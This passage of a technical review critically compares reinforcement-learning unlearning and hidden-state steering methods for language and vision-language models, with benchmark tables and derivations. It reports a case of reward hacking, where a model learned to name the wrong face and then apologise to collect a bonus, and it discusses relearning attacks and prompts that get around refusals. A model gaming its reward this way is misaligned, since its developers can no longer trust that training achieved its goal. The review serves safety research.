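| Original model | 70.3 | 74.7 | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| NPO | 39.0 | 35.3 | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| RULE, warm start only | 43.0 | 51.2 | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| RULE with GRPO | 16.8 | 38.3 | 27.7 | 73.7 |

RULE does much better than NPO on direct questions but slightly worse on attacks. Its score on attacks is also more than twice its score on direct questions, as one would expect from a model that has learned to refuse but still knows the answers. Another reinforcement learning algorithm, Reinforce++, lowered the overall forget score further, to 22.6, but the neighbour score fell to 64.2 and the attack score was still 35.0.

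The results look cleaner on MUSE-Books, a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget the Harry Potter novels. With 2.9 percent of the data on each side, RULE reduced the score for reciting passages from 58.4 to 0 and the score for answering questions about the books from 63.9 to 0.9. The score for other knowledge stayed at about 55. Plain gradient ascent reduced all three scores to zero.

Both stages of RULE were necessary. Without the warm start, the forget score stayed at 71.4. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the boundary prompts with questions about an unrelated person, the forget score fell to 19.9, but the neighbour score also fell, to 23.6, because the model refused almost everything. This suggests that a random sample of harmless prompts would not protect the chemistry students' questions.

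In a test that went beyond prompting, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a RULE-trained model on the original passages about the forgotten person and report that it resisted relearning the facts. This is encouraging but hard to interpret. Fine-tuning on plain text doesn't train a model to stop refusing questions, so it could have kept refusing whether or not it had lost the facts. Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem that RULE generalises better than supervised training on refusals, but the proof compares two upper limits on the error rate, and a lower upper limit doesn't guarantee a lower error rate.

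### Replaying the hard cases

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay What Matters*, kept RULE's reward but changed which answers the model learns from. They noticed that every answer to an easy prompt soon earns full marks, which leaves all the advantages at zero. The model keeps failing on prompts near the boundary, but GRPO discards those answers after a single use. Their version, ReRULE, stores every group of answers whose average reward is below 0.4 and trains on it again later. Because an earlier state of the model wrote these answers, ReRULE weights each one by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the earlier one, and limits extreme values. Replay can help only when some answers in a group scored better than others.

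The largest gain was on MUSE-Books, where the score for other knowledge rose from 46.3 to 56.2 with no loss of forgetting. However, the 46.3 comes from Pang and colleagues' rerun of RULE. Zhang and colleagues had reported 55.6 on the same test, so replay may mostly have made up for a weak rerun. Choosing hard cases did matter in Pang and colleagues' setup, because replaying randomly chosen groups left the score at 46.3. On RWKU, the overall forget score was 24.2 and the attack score 33.2, both somewhat better than the published results for RULE, but the helpfulness rating for refusals fell from 71.9 to 56.3. Replay added between 5 and 11 percent to the training time.

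Pang and colleagues' third benchmark, TOFU, consists of questions about invented authors, so researchers can train a comparison model that never saw the authors to be forgotten. That model's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 41 percent, because a guess about an author's life shares many words with the truth. The original model scored 99 percent, and RULE scored 13 percent with or without replay. They count a lower overlap as better forgetting, but measured against the comparison model, RULE overshot, because its model refuses to answer instead of guessing.

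TOFU also includes a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the comparison model behave alike on the forgotten questions. RULE did much better than the other methods, with a p-value of 0.165 against 0.007 or less, so its difference from the comparison model was not significant. But the test covered only two authors and 40 questions, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

### Penalising forbidden terms

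PURGE, a method by Zaradoukas and colleagues, rewards a model for avoiding certain terms. The model first answers a set of questions about a person. GPT-4 extracts names and concepts associated with the person from the answers, and the researchers check these and keep the 50 most descriptive terms. They then train the model with GRPO, giving each answer a reward of 1 if it contains none of the terms and 0 otherwise.

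They report that PURGE reaches 11 percent unlearning effectiveness on RWKU while keeping 98 percent of the model's usefulness. The first figure is low because the model still gave most of the answers it had given before. In Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the scores changed as follows:

| Method | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.3 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 53.6 |
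| PURGE | 42.8 | 42.2 | 48.1 | 44.4 |
| NPO | 29.6 | 25.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |

PURGE got about a sixth of the way to complete forgetting, if that means a score of zero. The 98 percent is also weak evidence in its favour, because a model that changes little will keep most of its usefulness anyway. NPO removed far more knowledge but did more damage to related knowledge, averaging 44 on the neighbour probes, compared with 52 for both PURGE and the original model.

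Zaradoukas and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of training text, since NPO used about 298,000 tokens per person, 22 times as many as PURGE. The reward is probably another cause, because an answer that states a fact in words outside the list still receives the full reward. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can miss paraphrases, and that the knowledge may still be in the internal representations and only be harder to retrieve. They also compared three Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and found that the larger models were harder to change.

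Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested whether a more informative reward would work better. One of their rewards depends on the number of forbidden terms in the answer, $n$:

$$r = e^{-n/\tau}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, which worked best, an answer with one forbidden term gets a reward of 0.14 and an answer with two gets 0.02. Another reward weights each term by how central it is to the person. It links terms with similar meanings into a network and ranks them with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. For Stephen King, his own name and *The Shining* have the largest weights. The reward is 1 minus the total weight of the terms in the answer, with a minimum of 0. Because the name is on the list, "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" counts as a violation here, although it gets the full reward under RULE.

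Graded rewards help most at the start of training. If four answers contain one, two, three and four forbidden terms, the binary reward is 0 for all of them and the model learns nothing. The exponential reward gives them advantages of about +1.7, −0.4, −0.7 and −0.7, so training reinforces the least bad answer. Later, when three answers are clean and the fourth contains a single term, the exponential rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.14. GRPO rescales these to the same advantages as the binary rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.

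After 100 training steps, the best PageRank reward had cut the forget scores by 25 percent and the binary reward by 13 percent. By step 1,500 the figures were 40 and 37 percent. PageRank reached the binary reward's final level by step 500, hence the claim that it is three times faster. The exponential reward finished at 35 percent, slightly behind the binary one, although according to the abstract both new rewards consistently did better. The winning version of PageRank, which spreads the weights more evenly over the terms, was the best of several tried on the same 20 people, so part of its small final lead may be chance. These percentages are not comparable with PURGE's original results because the untrained model's scores differ between the two papers, with 65.7 on the fill-in-the-blank probes in one and 48.3 in the other.

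### Rewarding individual tokens

All these rewards apply to the whole answer. In "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the title reveals the fact, but a penalty on the answer makes every word less likely. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should LLMs Forget* that tokens carrying the target knowledge made up less than 10 percent of the model's answers on RWKU. Their method, KARU, rewards or penalises those tokens individually.

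They derive the reward from the retraining standard. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a model retrained without the forget set, and let $v$ be a possible next token. To make the two models agree at one position in the text, training should reduce the KL divergence between their predictions, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v)\right]$$

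A reinforcement learning update has the same form, with the reward in place of the logarithm. Reducing the divergence is therefore equivalent to giving each token the reward

$$r(v) = -\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}$$

If the model gives "Carrie" a probability of 60 percent and the retrained model would give it 1 percent, the reward is about −4.1. Since nobody has the retrained model, Xu and colleagues keep only the sign of the reward. On questions about the forgotten person, a token that carries knowledge gets −1, a token that is part of a refusal gets +1, and all others get 0. They reverse the signs on questions that the model should still answer.

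The −1 follows from the derivation, but the +1 follows only if the retrained model is more likely to refuse than the current one. Xu and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work, which treats refusal as the desired behaviour. The comparison model on TOFU suggests that a model without the knowledge would often guess rather than refuse.

One of KARU's two further parts is a loss that makes the model's predictions more uncertain wherever a knowledge token would appear. Xu and colleagues had a language model invent 50 facts that the model could never have learned, and measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers. Its top choice had an average probability of 25 percent on the invented facts, compared with 68 percent on real ones. The loss pushes the model's predictions on forgotten facts towards the same uncertainty. The result is closer to real ignorance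 than a refusal is, but the loss still acts on output probabilities.

The other part does use hidden representations, though only to select training prompts. Xu and colleagues found that questions whose representations lay close to those of the forget set suffered the most collateral damage. They therefore trained more often on the closest of the questions to be kept. In their runs on Llama3-8B-Instruct, with GRPO for both reinforcement learning methods, the results were:

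| Method | Direct questions | Attacks | All forget probes | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 22.9 | 33.0 | 31.5 | 72.1 |
| RULE | 23.7 | 41.1 | 32.5 | 71.9 |
| KARU | 11.2 | 34.0 | 22.6 | 71.1 |

KARU improved on RULE by 9.9 points overall, but about half of that margin depends on the rerun, since Zhang and colleagues had reported 27.7 for RULE. The token-level reward alone lowered the score from 32.5 to 25.6, which was most of the gain. The uncertainty loss lowered it further to 22.1 but also reduced the neighbour score to 65.3, and the choice of training prompts then reversed most of that drop. However, KARU did no better than NPO on attacks. Rewards on text have made models much better at withholding answers to direct questions, though most of that advantage disappears when the questions are less direct.

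Xu and colleagues' examples also show how RULE's reward can fail. When asked where King was born, their RULE-trained model named the correct town. When asked about Confucius, it repeated several times that it was not sure about him, but in between it described him as a Chinese philosopher.

They also measured where training changed the model's predictions. Under RULE, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.77 at knowledge tokens and 0.25 elsewhere. Under KARU it was 1.13 and 0.22, so the token-level reward concentrated the change on knowledge tokens, as intended. Most of the change fell on the first token of each name or phrase, and later tokens were largely unaffected. This suggests that training blocks the start of the answer, and that someone who supplies the first token might get the rest. But the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict from the first, even without knowledge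 of the fact.

They also tracked how far the questions to be kept lay from the forget set in the model's hidden representations during training. The distances changed by 1.1 percent on average, and their order from nearest to farthest stayed almost the same, even though the model's behaviour changed greatly. As with Shenfeld and colleagues' Wikipedia paragraphs, though, this measurement covers material that training should leave alone.

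### The labels behind each reward

The methods that remove facts all rely on labels that the chemistry developer lacks.

| Method | Level of supervision | What the reward or training data required |
|---|---|---|
| Quark | General judge of outputs | A toxicity scorer |
| RULE, with or without replay | Forget prompts and names | Questions about the person, and the person's name |
| PURGE, with binary or graded rewards | Forget prompts and keywords | Questions about the person, and a list of forbidden terms |
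| KARU | Marked answers | Questions with their answers, from which a program extracts the knowledge tokens |

RULE needed more than this on MUSE-Books, where GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions from passages of the novels. PURGE's list comes partly from the model's own answers, which saves writing it from scratch, but someone has to name the person first.

RULE depends on labels because its reward for a reply depends on whether the prompt is about King or Rowling. A safety classifier that scores the finished answer doesn't need this information. The developer could reward any answer that passes the classifier, and add RULE's bonus for overlap with the original model's answer when the original answer also passes. This would require the same level of supervision as Quark, with no names or keywords, and would keep some of RULE's protection for harmless questions.

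## Experiments that change the representations of vision-language models

A reward on text does not determine which weights will change. Two methods published in 2026 combine reinforcement learning with a deliberate change to the hidden representations of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small projector converts them to the format of token vectors, and a language decoder (an ordinary language model) processes them together with the question and writes the answer.

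### Training only the vision encoder

Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) introduced HFRU, an unlearning method that freezes the decoder and trains only the vision encoder, in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*. They argue that unlearning methods which train the decoder mostly teach it to avoid certain words. The decoder stops writing "dog", but the vectors it receives still represent a dog, so the model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture contains a dog.

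The first stage is a warm start. The original model writes a caption for each photograph in the forget set, and a program replaces the target word with the name of another animal. For example, "The image is a close-up of a dog's face" might become "The image is a close-up of a rabbit's face." The encoder then trains on the photographs and their altered captions, along with unaltered examples of things to keep. Because the decoder can't change, the encoder can fit the altered captions only by turning photographs of dogs into vectors that the decoder describes as something else.

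The second stage is GRPO with five answers per prompt. For a photograph in the forget set, the reward is

$$r = -\lambda_1 n + \lambda_2 b$$

where $n$ is the number of words in the answer that name the target, and $b$ is 1 if the answer contains a word for a broader category and 0 otherwise. Jia and colleagues call the second term an abstraction reward. For animals, $\lambda_1$ is 0.3 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.5. The list for "dog" includes 27 synonyms, such as "puppy" and "rottweiler", and the broader words include "animal", "pet" and "creature". For a photograph in the retain set, the reward is 1 if the answer contains a keyword for something to be kept.

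Suppose the photograph shows a dog on a lawn and the model writes these five answers:

| Answer | Words that count | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog lies on the grass. The dog has a light coat. | "dog" twice | −0.6 | −1.46 |
| A puppy lies on the grass. | "puppy" | −0.3 | −0.68 |
| A rabbit lies on the grass. | none | 0 | +0.10 |
| A dog, a popular pet, lies on the grass. | "dog" and "pet" | +0.2 | +0.63 |
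| An animal lies on the grass. | "animal" | +0.5 | +1.41 |

Training most strongly reinforces the answer that is vague but true. Without the abstraction reward, the "rabbit" and "animal" answers would both get a reward of 0 and an advantage of +1.07, so nothing would discourage the model from inventing a rabbit. One weakness of the reward is that an answer that names the dog and adds "pet" still gets a positive advantage in this group.

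### Results on objects and faces

Jia and colleagues used two datasets. PACS contains pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles, and they chose dogs and elephants as the targets for unlearning. They also took 500 images of each of ten public figures from VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs. The model was to forget three of these people (Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne) and remember the other seven.

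They tested the model with the original prompts, with reworded prompts, and with yes-or-no questions such as "Is the person in the image Alex Ferguson?" Forgetting is the share of answers about a target that don't name it or, for yes-or-no questions, don't say "yes". Retention is the share of answers about the other objects and people that do name them or say "yes". A hallucination is a confident statement that the picture shows another specific animal or person.

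They compared HFRU with eight other methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. The table shows the strongest competitor on each dataset, judged by the average of the forgetting and retention scores. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and SAUCE uses a sparse autoencoder to suppress features of the target. All figures are percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with forgetting before the slash and retention after it.

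| Data and method | Original prompts | Reworded prompts | Yes-or-no questions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, original model | 5.0 / 95.7 | 9.0 / 93.8 | 1.3 / 90.2 | 0 |
| PACS, SimNPO | 78.8 / 79.4 | 48.0 / 91.3 | 99.5 / 0.9 | 0 |
| PACS, HFRU | 99.3 / 99.5 | 99.8 / 96.8 | 99.5 / 96.8 | 0.3 |
| VGGFace2, original model | 22.3 / 80.6 | 17.7 / 81.1 | 1.3 / 99.3 | 3.7 |
| VGGFace2, SAUCE | 93.7 / 70.6 | 94.3 / 61.1 | 92.0 / 70.6 | 20.7 |
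| VGGFace2, HFRU | 99.7 / 99.7 | 99.7 / 99.6 | 96.3 / 99.3 | 1.3 |

HFRU did well on every kind of prompt, and the model's average score on four general vision benchmarks stayed at about 60 percent. HFRU also worked on sketches, which Jia and colleagues had left out of training, with at least 98.9 percent forgetting and about 95 percent retention. After RMU, the model left the animal out of 92.5 percent of its descriptions but said "yes" to 98 percent of the yes-or-no questions about it, which is the problem HFRU was meant to solve.

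The comparison left out a strong competitor, MMUnlearner, which updates only the weights that matter most for the target. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) later tested it on the same faces. It reached 100 percent forgetting and 87 percent retention with the original prompts, but only 59 percent forgetting on yes-or-no questions. HFRU's clearest advantage is therefore on those questions.

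It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from reinforcement learning. On PACS, GRPO without the warm start reached 99.3 percent forgetting on yes-or-no questions, while the warm start alone reached 70 percent. On faces, the warm start alone did better, reaching 91.7 percent compared with 50.3 percent for GRPO alone. But after the warm start alone, the model gave a wrong name for 87 percent of the forgotten faces, and GRPO corrected nearly all of these hallucinations.

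HFRU also improved the model's recognition of the faces it was supposed to keep, from 80.6 to 99.7 percent. When Jia and colleagues removed the reward for retained images, recognition returned to 80.6 percent. So on the original prompts, the reward improved the model's recognition of these seven faces but did little to protect what it already knew.

### When the abstraction reward prevents hallucination

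In a lemma about the abstraction reward, Jia and colleagues prove that the best policy under the full reward produces fewer hallucinations on the forget set than the best policy under the penalty alone. The proof uses the earlier formula for the optimal policy. The bonus raises the reward of answers that contain a broader word, which increases the total $Z$ in the denominator. A hallucinated answer gets no bonus, so its numerator stays the same and its probability falls.

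This argument assumes that the reference model sometimes uses a broader word and that hallucinated answers never contain one. The first assumption is easy to satisfy, but the second can fail. For example, the hallucination "A rabbit, a small animal, lies on the grass" receives the full bonus.

The lemma's conclusion can then be false. Suppose the reference model describes the photograph in five ways:

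| Description | Reference model | Best policy, penalty only | Best policy, full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the dog | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Doesn't mention the animal | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| "An animal" | 10% | 25% | 67% |
| "A rabbit" | 5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| "A rabbit, a small animal" | 5% | 12.5% | 33% |

Jia and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.01. At that value, a bonus of 0.5 multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{50}$ before rescaling, so nearly all the probability goes to answers with a broader word. The share of hallucinations rises from 25 to 33 percent.

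In most of Jia and colleagues' experiments, the abstraction reward worked as intended. Removing it raised the hallucination rate from 0.3 to 27 percent on PACS and from 1.3 to 99.7 percent on faces. However, they saw reward hacking on faces with another model, Qwen3-VL-4B. A face has no natural broader category, so they used "sorry" as the bonus word to encourage apologies for not knowing. With GRPO alone, the model learned to give a wrong name, reconsider, and then say sorry for the mistake, which earned the bonus, and it hallucinated on 58 percent of the forgotten faces. They reduced this to 1 percent by adding proper refusals to the warm start and training the whole model on them, so in this one set-up the decoder changed as well.

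### Shifting activations toward unfamiliar faces

Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASRU*, a paper at the ICML conference, change the representations inside the language decoder instead. Their method resembles RULE's two stages, except that the warm start acts on activations. They want the model to process a forgotten person's photograph as it would a stranger's. To find out what that looks like internally, they show the model computer-generated faces that it has never seen, together with questions about private details. They then take the average activation at the last token in one middle layer, and do the same for the forget set. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

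$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{unseen}} - \bar{h}_{\text{forget}}$$

The target for each forget example is $h(x) + \lambda v$, and the target for each retain example is its old activation $h(x)$. At $\lambda = 1$, the average forget activation would equal the average for unseen faces. Guang and colleagues used $\lambda = 3$ for Qwen3-VL-4B but 0.2 for the 8B version, which moves the activations a fifth of the way to that average.

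To make the shift permanent, they change a single matrix $W$, the last one in the layer's feed-forward block. If the rows of $H$ are the inputs to this matrix and the rows of $T$ are the desired results, the best least-squares fit has a closed form:

$$W^* = (H^\top H + \gamma I)^{-1} H^\top T$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. This would take one calculation and no training loop. However, the pseudocode and training settings in the same paper describe three rounds of ordinary gradient training on that matrix, so the closed form may not be what produced the results.

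GRPO then refines the boundary between refusing and answering. For a forgotten person, a refusal gets a reward of 1 and the correct answer gets 0. For a similar person in the retain set, these rewards are reversed. Other answers get 0.1 or 0.5, depending on how much they overlap with the correct one.

Guang and colleagues tested ASRU on MLLMU-Bench, which has profiles of 500 invented people and 153 real celebrities. They first fine-tuned each model on the invented profiles, then made it forget 5 percent of them. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's multiple-choice accuracy in percent and how much its free-text answers overlap with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

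| Method | Forgotten people, multiple choice | Forgotten people, free text | Retained people, multiple choice | Retained people, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 55.0 | 0.60 | 51.6 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 46.7 | 0.54 | 46.7 | 0.49 |
| MMUnlearner | 43.2 | 0.58 | 46.8 | 0.49 |
| Steering alone | 54.2 | 0.58 | 51.9 | 0.56 |
| GRPO alone | 48.3 | 0.55 | 55.5 | 0.55 |
| ASRU | 30.8 | 0.40 | 53.7 | 0.54 |

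ASRU removed more of the targeted knowledge than the other methods and preserved more of the knowledge it was meant to keep. But steering the representations did almost nothing by itself, and mainly gave GRPO some refusals to reinforce. In the 4B model, refusals made up 1 percent of sampled answers at weak steering strengths and 5 percent at the strength Guang and colleagues chose.

The 8B model still correctly answered 45 percent of the altered questions about forgotten people, compared with 62.5 percent before unlearning. Some of these correct answers will be guesses. Scores for a comparison model like the one in TOFU would show how many, but Guang and colleagues don't report any.

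The abstract of *ASRU* reports a 24.6 percent improvement in unlearning and a 5.8-fold improvement in the quality of the generated text. The first figure is an average over the two Qwen models. The second needs more caution because the quality score is 0 for a correct answer and up to 5 for a refusal that fits the question, so it measures much the same thing that the training rewarded. The score also depends heavily on the judge model. ASRU's refusals scored 2.98 with GPT-4o-mini and 1.30 with Claude 4.5, although ASRU came first with every judge.

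### How deep the removal goes

Jia and colleagues claim that HFRU removes a concept from the model's visual representations, and the design gives this claim some support. A model could satisfy a text-only reward by disconnecting a hidden value from the output, as in the earlier toy model. HFRU prevents that particular edit because the output weights are in the frozen decoder. The vision encoder also doesn't receive the question, so it can't learn to react to the words "Alex Ferguson". If the answer to a yes-or-no question changes, the vectors for the photograph must have changed. When Jia and colleagues also trained the decoder, forgetting on these questions dropped sharply.

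But the yes-or-no questions test only what the original decoder can extract from the changed vectors. The encoder could move the information that identifies a face into a direction the decoder doesn't use, and another network could still extract it. Training a new probe on the changed vectors would test for this.

Jia and colleagues offer image reconstructions as more direct evidence. They trained a network to translate the hidden states from the model's last layer into the input format of an image generator. After most other methods, the generated pictures still resembled the forgotten person or object, but after HFRU they did not. This shows that the hidden states changed a great deal, but they may still contain the information. Jia and colleagues trained the translating network on the original model, so it could fail because HFRU encodes the same information differently. The generator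 also fills in plausible details of its own, and the evidence consists of a few selected images without a measured score.

The results are less favourable when researchers try to recover the forgotten knowledge. In their later study, Lin and colleagues, who also developed HFRU, briefly retrained the unlearned model on some of the forgotten photographs. With 1 percent of the photographs, about a dozen images, forgetting on yes-or-no questions fell from 96 to 39 percent. With 25 percent, forgetting on the original open question fell from 99.7 to 3.3 percent, although retention also fell by half.

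A dozen photographs seem too few to teach a model three faces from scratch, so the first result suggests that some of the old knowledge had survived. But the correct answer to every yes-or-no question in the test is "yes", so the scores would look the same if the extra training merely made the model more inclined to say "yes". The result for 25 percent is even harder to interpret, because several hundred photographs with names could teach the faces from scratch. Separating these explanations would require giving the same extra training to a model that had never learned the faces. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) uses such a control for image classifiers, since general visual features can make even an unknown class easy to learn.

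There is less reason to expect deep removal from ASRU. RMU pushes all forget examples toward one point, whereas ASRU's steering adds the same vector to each of them, so if it hits its targets exactly, the differences between the forgotten people remain. A probe that could identify them before training should still work afterwards. Guang and colleagues plotted the activations and found that forgotten and retained people overlapped before training and formed separate clusters after it. They present this as a sign of a sharper refusal boundary, which it is, but it also means that the model distinguishes the forgotten people from the retained people more clearly than before. ASRU held up against reworded prompts and prompts designed to get around refusals, but Guang and colleagues did not test it with further training.

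Both methods also leave some routes to the knowledge open by design. A typed question without an image never passes through the vision encoder, so after HFRU the model should describe Alex Ferguson's career as it did before. HFRU removes only the link from his face to his name. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, looked for where a model stores facts about invented people, such as where they live. They copied weights from a model that had learned the profiles into one that had not. Copying only the decoder's feed-forward blocks restored about 80 percent as much knowledge as copying the attention blocks too. They also found that changes to the vision encoder carry the greatest risk of harming general vision. These findings suggest that the encoder is the wrong place to remove facts about a person. They don't contradict HFRU's results, because recognising a face and knowing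 facts about its owner are different abilities. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning individuals, similarly found that current methods often leave knowledge about a person intact.

### Labels and targets

Both methods need more labels than a general judge of outputs would. HFRU requires photographs of each target, sorted by what they show, and lists of keywords, synonyms and broader words for it. Jia and colleagues list this manual work as a limitation. ASRU requires photographs of the people the model should forget, questions and correct answers about them, and a set of similar people it should remember.

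The targets are also much simpler than the chemistry developer's. Whether a photograph shows a dog or a face is a yes-or-no question, and a short list of words covers most ways of naming either one. Hazardous know-how has no such list, and it reaches a text-only model through ordinary words instead of a separate encoder.

Restricting which weights may change does not require labels, however. The developer could use the safety classifier's score as the reward, train only the early and middle layers of the language model, and freeze the rest. As with HFRU, the later layers could not learn to withhold the answer, though the hazardous information might remain in a form that they don't use.

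## Experiments in which a trained controller edits hidden states

A controller is a small network that edits a model's hidden representations while the model runs. The reward trains only the controller and leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas the earlier methods that train on a reward all change them. The chemistry developer could train a controller on the safety classifier's score, without naming any substance or technique, for a small fraction of what it costs to train the model itself.

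### Steering by predicted reward

Kong and colleagues published RE-Control, an early method of this kind, in 2024. They treat the language model as a dynamical system, which in control theory is a system whose current state determines its next state, apart from some randomness. The state consists of the model's hidden representations, the prompt sets the initial state, and the randomness comes from sampling each token. Engineers can usually steer such a system with a control signal. A language model has no such input, so Kong and colleagues add a vector $u_t$ to each hidden state to serve as one.

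To choose a good $u_t$, the controller has to know which states lead to good answers, but a reward model scores only finished answers. Kong and colleagues therefore train a value function $V$, a network of two or three layers that predicts the final score from the current hidden state. It should satisfy the Bellman equation

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,V(s_{t+1})\,]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at token $t$, and the value at the last token is the reward itself. If the next token is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0.9 or to one worth 0.1, the current state is worth 0.5. For training data, they had the unedited model answer the prompts in HH-RLHF, a dataset of 161,000 human preferences between answers. They scored each answer and saved the hidden state at every token. At the last token $V$ learns to predict the score, and at every earlier token it learns to match its own prediction for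 the next state.

When a user asks a question, the controller starts from $u_t = 0$ at each token and repeats the update

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \alpha\, \nabla V(s_t + u_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient is the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest. On Vicuna-7B, a chat model, Kong and colleagues took 30 steps with $\alpha = 0.5$ before the model chose its token. The value function assumes that nobody will edit the later tokens. A full solution would retrain it on the steered model's answers and repeat, but they stopped after one round to stay close to the original model.

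The win rate was the share of 300 test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one humans had chosen as better in the dataset.

| Method (Vicuna-7B) | Win rate | Mean reward | Hours to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 5.89 | 0.60 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 66.0% | 5.91 | 0.69 |
| Adding a fixed vector | 64.3% | 5.91 | 0.65 |
| Choosing tokens with a value function | 74.6% | 6.11 | 32.13 |
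| RE-Control | 75.6% | 6.21 | 0.85 |
| RE-Control with instructions | 80.3% | 6.27 | 0.93 |

The sampling error on 300 prompts is about 2.5 points, so the 18-point gain over the original model is real, but the one-point lead over choosing tokens is within the error. Falcon-7B, a weaker model, improved from 42.3 to 58.0 percent. On Vicuna, RE-Control also earned a mean reward of 6.21, compared with 6.09 and 6.05 for two standard fine-tuning methods.

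GPT-4 judged helpfulness and detail as well as safety, so a higher win rate doesn't always mean safer answers. When a user asked how to wreck a car for the insurance money, the original model wrote "It is not" and stopped, while the steered model wrote a full refusal. In another example, both versions refused to help someone conceal a gun, and the steered refusal was longer. But when asked how to lie one's way to the top of an organization, the original model listed ways to do it and the steered model declined. Too many steps, or steps that were too large, made the text incoherent, and the measures of its variety and relevance dropped almost to zero.

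### What an edit to the last layer changes

Kong and colleagues edited only the last layer. Only the matrix that scores the next token uses that layer's output, so the edit can affect later computation only through the token the model picks. Given the same text, the hidden representations in every earlier layer are the same with or without the controller.

Kong and colleagues argue that editing activations is more flexible than changing token probabilities. That may be true for edits to earlier layers, but editing the last layer is just a way of changing those probabilities. Their results fit this reading. The method in the table that chooses tokens scored the candidates with RE-Control's value function and did about as well as RE-Control, whose main advantage was that it ran almost 40 times faster.

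The earlier toy model shows that such an edit can make a hazardous answer unlikely while leaving the underlying fact almost fully encoded. Before the edit, $h_2$ encodes the fact (5 for pairs of chemicals that react, 0 for the rest), $h_1$ is always 1, and a reacting pair gets the hazardous answer with a probability of 70 percent. Suppose the value of a state is the probability that the answer passes the classifier. The gradient is then about (0.74, −0.21), so one step with $\alpha = 1$ raises $h_1$ from 1 to 1.74 but lowers $h_2$ only from 5 to 4.79. The probability of the hazardous answer drops to 12 percent, and a second step lowers it to 3 percent.

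Most of this effect comes from increasing $h_1$, which is the same for every pair. $h_2$ is still about 4.7 for pairs that react and close to 0 for pairs that don't, so a probe on the edited state would still identify which pairs react without error.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) describes a related method that reads hidden states without editing them. A small network is trained on the hidden states and used to choose among candidate continuations. Each answer has a safety budget that shrinks with every unsafe passage, and an answer that uses up its budget receives an enormous penalty. The paper proves that a policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability one. The proof assumes that the search finds such a policy and that the safety costs are correct. In the experiments, 91 percent of answers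 were safe for Alpaca-7B and 100 percent for Beaver-7B-v3.

### Training the value function on preferences

Later work changed how the value function learns. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, point out that datasets like HH-RLHF consist of pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, while RE-Control uses only single scores. They add two terms to the training loss. The first is

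$$-\log \sigma\big(V(s^{\text{preferred}}) - V(s^{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the states are those at the end of each answer. It pushes the two values apart. The second term is the squared difference between the value of the model's own answer and the value of the preferred one, and is meant to prevent extreme predictions.

Ashrafi and colleagues tested two models on two datasets with three judge models, and Pref-CTRL had a higher win rate than RE-Control in all 12 comparisons. It won by 0.2 to 6.7 points, but half of the gains were 0.5 points or less. They mark even the 0.2-point gains as statistically significant, but on 1,000 test prompts that is a difference of two answers, which no ordinary test would find significant. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence for a small improvement.

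The Pref-CTRL results also qualify the claim that controllers can match fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned with DPO, which learns from the same kind of preference pairs, beat Pref-CTRL in 10 of the 12 comparisons. A developer who can retrain the model therefore has little reason to choose a controller for better behaviour.

### Steering only when danger is predicted

RE-Control edits every token of every answer, including answers that were already harmless. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) introduces BRT-Align, which intervenes only when it predicts a harmful answer. It borrows reachability analysis from control engineering, where engineers use it to work out which states of a robot or aircraft will lead to a crash.

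In place of a crash they use offensive text. A classifier trained on tweets reads the answer up to token $t$ and gives a probability $c_t$ that it is offensive. The safety margin is $\ell_t = 0.5 - c_t$, which is negative when the text is more likely offensive than not. The value of a state is the worst margin from that point on:

$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \ge t}\, \ell_\tau$$

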